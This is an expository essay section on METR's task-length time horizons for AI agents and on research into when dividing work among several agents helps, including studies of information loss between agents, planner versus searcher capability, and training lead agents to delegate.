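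## Long tasks and division of labour in deployed agents

PaperBench and SWE-bench each cover one kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares many kinds of task by how long a skilled person needs to do them. By this measure, the tasks commercial agents can do have grown from seconds to days of human work in about seven years, and growth sped up around the time outcome training became common. Some of these agents also hand parts of a job to other agents, so they show how well decomposition works in ordinary use.

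### How METR measures a task's length

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and security. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

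P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR tests scaffolds on a separate set of tasks and picks a suitable one for each model. Its published time horizons therefore apply to a model and scaffold together.

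METR doesn't count a task as long if someone could easily split it into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The currency job is like that too. METR's scale therefore leaves out the work that is easiest to compose from short steps.

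### From two seconds to a working week

The table gives the length of task at which each model succeeded about half the time.

| Model | Outcome training | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | No | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | Yes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Yes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Yes | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Yes | About 12 hours |
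| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes | About a working week |

The figure for GPT-2, a base model, comes from a short news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives the figure for o3. AXRP's interview with one of its authors, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), quotes the figure for Opus 4.5.

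The later figures are much less certain. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, but most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The same article gives the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and credits it to the news site The Information.

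Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects individual time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

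### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a simple rule explains METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate halves every time the task gets longer by one horizon:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so METR's scale would directly measure the per-step success rate. It also predicts that an agent's horizon for 80% success is about a third of its horizon for 50%.

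GPT-5 fits the rule only roughly. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual horizon is 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. The last column below is based on METR's type of curve, drawn through GPT-5's two horizons.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
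| 10 hours | 5% | 23% |

The difference at ten hours depends partly on the curve METR chose, but results on individual tasks show the problem more directly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, all six attempts would end the same way on only 3% to 7% of these tasks. Most failures therefore depend on the particular task, as in Checkers Jumping, where a few moves caused nearly all the errors.

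In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another departure from a constant failure rate. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, a model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at 95% of the 2-minute tasks and 50% of the 30-minute ones. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

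### What the trend says about outcome training

METR's trend began years before outcome-trained reasoning models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He noted that companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning without any very large jump.

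Fithian's result suggests the later speed-up may be larger than it looks. On the seven-month trend, models would have crossed the easy stretch from 3 to 30 minutes between about 2022 and early 2024. The chart would then overstate progress just before the first reasoning models appeared.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. At that point, a company can no longer multiply its reinforcement learning budget quickly and can increase it only as fast as its total spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

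None of this isolates the effect of outcome training, because the models also changed in size, training data, tools and how much they write before answering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Outcome training can improve all of these, but so can a larger base model or imitation of runs in which the agent recovers from mistakes.

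Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing *MIT Technology Review*, that reinforcement learning drove gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them good enough to use. The newest models were still improving at this task, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

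We would expect this pattern if outcome training matters a lot. But scaffolds also work best when they can run tests and retry, so the pattern could appear without any outcome training.

Success on ordinary work may lag further behind. Faisal reports calculations by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam put the horizon for an 80% success rate on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

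### Which tasks gain from several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested when a team of agents does better than one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), they ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system puts their results together without comparing them.
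- **Centralised:** a lead agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with each other.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also exchange some messages.

Tools and prompts stayed the same. The members of each team split a fixed total number of turns, so each got fewer than an agent working alone. The table shows the change in average score relative to the single agent.

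| Benchmark | Work | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts in many documents | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Typing commands | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

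On the financial tasks, several agents could search different sources at once, and the centralised team raised the score from 35% to 63%. PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each action depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. It used up its turns on messages.

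Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once the single agent scored above about 45%. In a later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they report that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the configurations they checked on the two programming benchmarks. They call the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

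The effect of this threshold is hard to separate from that of task structure. The single agent scored 35% on the financial tasks, which are easy to divide, and 57% on PlanCraft, which isn't easy to divide. Either the single agent's score or the ease of dividing the tasks could explain both results. The full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, and the programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

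The paper's error "amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

If the threshold holds, outcome training reduces how much a team can improve on a single agent, because it raises the single agent's score. Most of the models in the study already had such training, so the study can't show how much teams would help a model trained only by imitation.

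Teams of agents can still be worthwhile for a developer willing to pay more. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), Pedro Santos cites Anthropic's report that a lead agent with helpers beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test but used many more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the total tokens used to build web applications kept rising as the team grew, although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents.

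### What gets lost between agents

A team loses information whenever one agent summarises its work for another. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) tried to calculate how much. Suppose the currency job depends on 100 findings, each a place in the code that assumes dollars. A single agent can read all 100 findings itself, or ten helpers can each look for ten and report to a lead agent, which makes two tiers.

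In Rong He's model, an agent that receives b items passes on each one with probability C·b^(−δ). C is the chance that a lone item survives, and δ measures how much crowding hurts. There is also a chance μ that a helper understands its instructions. With N findings and k tiers, each agent receives N^(1/k) items, so the expected number that reach the final answer is

Y = Cᵏ · μᵏ⁻¹ · N^(1−δ)

The crowding term is the same for any number of tiers because smaller groups lose fewer items at each summary, but each item goes through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra tier also multiplies the yield by C·μ, which can't be more than 1, so in this model splitting the work never increases the number of findings that survive.

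Rong He estimated the three constants from existing records of agents at work:

- **C = 0.571.** In 550 cases, a search returned a single result. The agent's next turn mentioned it 57.1% of the time.
- **δ = 0.34.** In 600 research runs, agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many.
- **μ = 0.939.** In 1,012 runs by teams of agents, about one set of instructions in 16 went wrong.

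With these values, each additional tier loses 46% of the findings. Extra tiers can still help, because mistakes that enter the lead agent's context stay there for the whole job. If each item an agent reads has a 2% chance of being wrong, a single agent reading 100 items has a 13% chance of reading no mistakes, while a lead agent reading ten summaries has an 82% chance.

| Tiers | Findings that survive, of 100 | Chance of no mistakes in the lead agent's context | Product |
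|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.7 |

Two tiers are best for 100 findings, three for 10,000, and only eight for 100 trillion. The tree of people in HCH has no depth limit, but on these figures ten tiers would keep just 0.4% of what one agent keeps.

The 57% figure probably exaggerates the loss. Rong He measured whether a search result appeared in the same agent's next turn, and didn't measure a helper's report to a lead agent. A result that the agent rightly ignored also counts as lost. The calculation is very sensitive to the share of items each summary keeps. If that share were 95%, ten tiers would keep 36% of what one agent keeps.

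The benefit of extra tiers in the model also depends on the strong assumptions that a single mistake ruins the job and that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding. In practice, a helper that reaches a false conclusion may well include it in its report. Rong He acknowledges that the first assumption is a problem and that the data have several limits, including that the estimate of μ rests mainly on one system. The study has a single author, and nobody has tested the formula by building the same system with one, two and three tiers.

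The study's direct observations of deployed agents don't depend on the formula. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex used a helper, and no helper had helpers of its own. Agents that delegated usually did so early. Agents were no more likely to delegate when their context was fuller, although relieving a full context is a standard reason for using helpers.

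Cost may explain why delegation is rare. Rong He estimates that, for the same spending, two tiers deliver more than a single tier only when a job has more than about 400 findings. The median session had 22 tool results with Claude Code and 40 with Codex.

### Planning matters more than searching

Helpers may not need to be very capable if they get clear questions. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested this with a system much like factored cognition. A planner splits a question into subquestions. Each goes to a searcher that is given only that subquestion, searches Wikipedia and returns a short report. A separate model, which stays the same throughout, writes the answer from these reports.

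They ran the system on 3,869 questions, most of which need several facts, and changed the size of one role at a time.

| Planner | Searcher | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-32B | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |

A better planner added 11.3 percentage points, while a better searcher added only 2.6. For example, when asked for an earl's paternal grandmother, the strong planner asked who his father was, and then who the father's mother was. The small planner began by asking for the earl's mother, so the final answer was wrong even though the searcher answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same thing with maths problems, most of which a model could solve once a person had split them up.

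The searcher can matter more under a weaker planner. With Qwen3-14B as the planner, replacing the smallest searcher with a second Qwen3-14B raised the score from 32.3% to 36.6%. The planners differed in training as well as size, so the gain doesn't show whether planning has to be learned from rewards.

Splitting also beat a single agent at every model size, by 4.5 to 8.6 points. The gain was smallest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that capable agents benefit less from teams.

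Designers also have to choose how many workers to divide a task among. Santos split a sales-tax decision into five fixed steps and assigned them to one, two, three or five workers. Accuracy was 72% with one worker, 83% with two or three, and 77% with five. With one worker, many errors began at the step that decides which country's rules apply. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the final step, where one worker combines the others' results. The pilot used only 40 invented cases, and none of its main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

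### Training agents to delegate

A searcher's job is short and well defined, so it suits imitation training. Cai, Zhao and Li found that an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter searcher almost never searched a second time, even when the first search had failed. A much stronger model did so in 40% of cases. They trained the small model to imitate successful runs, including some where the stronger model needed a second search. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner, the trained searcher reached 41.8%, as good as using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, and used 37% fewer tokens for searching.

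Composed imitation works well in one role here, though with some help from outcomes, since the researchers kept only runs that led to correct answers. They also tried an 8-billion-parameter searcher that had learned from rewards to answer whole questions by itself. It matched the others on exact answers but did worst when another model judged whether answers were right in substance. Cai, Zhao and Li think it kept trying to plan the whole search again when it had only a small question to answer.

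Developers have trained the planning role by imitation and by reinforcement learning. SearchSwarm (Cai, Zhao and Li) learns to delegate by imitating examples that a model produced with a scaffold's guidance. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also used imitation for their recursive language models, training Qwen3-8B on selected runs by a larger model. WideSeek-R1 instead uses reinforcement learning to train the lead agent and its helpers together, as copies of one model with separate contexts.

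Training a lead agent and its helpers together makes it hard to assign credit. If the team gets a wrong answer, the lead agent may have asked a bad question, or a helper may have answered a good one badly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, avoided this problem when it trained the "agent swarm" in its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by using reinforcement learning to change only the lead agent. The main reward was for the result of the whole task. Early in training, the lead agent also earned a bonus for running helpers in parallel, because otherwise it tended to do all the work itself. Moonshot then gradually phased out the bonus.

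Outcome training in Kimi K2.5 teaches the lead agent to split tasks in whatever way raises the final score, including ways that no person would have thought of. This could help with the planning errors that limited Cai, Zhao and Li's system, but it also weakens Ought's original reason for splitting tasks, which was that people would understand each part. A supervisor can still read the subquestions, but the reward doesn't favour ones that a person would find easy to check.
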